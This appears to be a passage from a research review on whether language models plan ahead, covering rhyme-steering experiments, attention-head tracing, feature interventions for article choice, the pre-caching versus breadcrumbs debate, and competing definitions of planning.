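Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They average a model's activations over first lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ick", and over lines that end in another, such as "-ain". The difference, multiplied by 1.5, is a steering vector,

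$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ick}}\big),$$

which they add to the activation of a single token at a single layer. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, usually about as reliably as the model rhymes without steering. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The 2024 paragraph transplants and the later tests of layers and tokens used Gemma 2 9B. There is separate evidence that a newline's activation in this model can influence later text in a full context, at least for rhymes. Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads in layers 30 and 31. In four couplets, giving only these heads their steered activations recovered 59% to 93% of the effect on the model's choice of words. Both layers are within the range where the layer swaps changed the paragraph topic,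 layers 25 to 35. This overlap may be a coincidence, since the same heads contributed little when the model answered questions.

To test whether the second line's wording leads up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the second line's last word, then had the model fill in that word. For example, the model had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing that the previous line ended in "brick". If the wording leads up to the rhyme, the model should still often choose a word ending in "-ick", such as "trick". All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that all the models plan implicitly, though the small ones do so more weakly.

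Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the models did little to prepare for a rhyme in the words before it. They weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. They next removed the last word of the original and steered second lines and had the model complete each one, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering had not prepared for it noticeably better than the original words.

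Differences between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so even a slight hint in the second line can raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and the steering, which already supplies the rhyme and may hide a small contribution from the preceding words. Both results could hold if a line's words hint slightly at its rhyme but the model mostly finds the rhyme when it reaches that position. Larger Qwen3 models also had a few features for specific upcoming words. Steering with these sometimes produced whole phrases, such as "in the night", but they appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

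The evidence is clearer for text one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" requires "an". Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that need it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active in the 14B model before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and in models that had got the article wrong, multiplying their activations by five made it more likely. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the accountant features work largely through other features that promote the article.

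### Stored for later or useful by accident

Even if later tokens read the topic from the break, the model need not have put it there for them. Wu, Morris and Levine's *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) concerns this question of origin. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors. If $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the error in predicting the token after position $j$, the signal that reaches the activation $x_i$ is

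$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The sum rewards pre-caching, in which the model computes things at position $i$ for later tokens to use. The GPT-2 experiment described earlier removed the sum, so only breadcrumbs could remain. The researchers also found that pre-caching matters more in larger models, where it is no longer negligible.

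*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) followed this up in Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. They compared how much each map relied on a feature with how much that feature served pre-caching. The correlation was negative at every distance, so features that help with the next token contributed more to the look-ahead than pre-cached ones. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The experiment tested exact tokens in ordinary text, and a paragraph's topic might behave differently.

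The paragraph results are compatible with both breadcrumbs and pre-caching. A model about to write "Lighthouses" needs the topic at the break just to predict that word. If it also reads the topic from there when writing later tokens, the topic is a breadcrumb that the model uses. The topic could also be pre-cached information that a given continuation never needs, because the instruction supplies the same topic. Patching can show whether the model uses the information, but not why the model learned to put it there.

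Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training might produce little preparation because the model always receives the correct preceding tokens. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is given "an" anyway, so failing to prepare causes an error on only that one token. Models that learn from their own outputs, as in some reinforcement learning, have to continue from their own mistakes and may be under more pressure to prepare. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but this is weak support because instruction tuning can differ from ordinary training in many other ways.

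### What to call planning

Under the decodability hypothesis, the paragraph results already count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that this definition is too broad. Their counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

The objection is more to the word "planning" than to the measurements. The 2025 results all still hold if "plan" is read as "information about the next paragraph". But Pochinkov and colleagues sometimes go further than their definition. For example, they conclude that models "do maintain recognizable paragraph-level plans" while leaving open whether the information has any effect.

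Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word or concept has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a context that suits it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to produce the word. But the representation meets the backward condition only if it also causes the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" anyway.

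The distinction between explicit and implicit steering suggests a different test. A researcher could insert a sentence about trucks into the lighthouse paragraph and see whether the model goes back to lighthouses, as explicit steering would require. But because the instruction is still in the context, a return would show only that the model keeps to its topic, not that it stored the topic at the break. To find out whether it did, the researcher would have to repeat the test with the activation at the break altered.

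The backward condition is hard to apply to a paragraph's topic. A rhyme comes at the end of its line, so the words before it can lead up to it. A paragraph that opens with "Lighthouses warn ships" names its topic in its first word, so nothing in the paragraph comes before it. A better target is a late detail, such as the remark that the oldest lighthouses burned wood. A researcher could look for this remark in the activation at the break, remove it, and check whether the earlier sentences still lead up to the lighthouses' age. With Llama 3.2 3B, such a detail would be hard to find at the break, because the trained map rarely recovers details.
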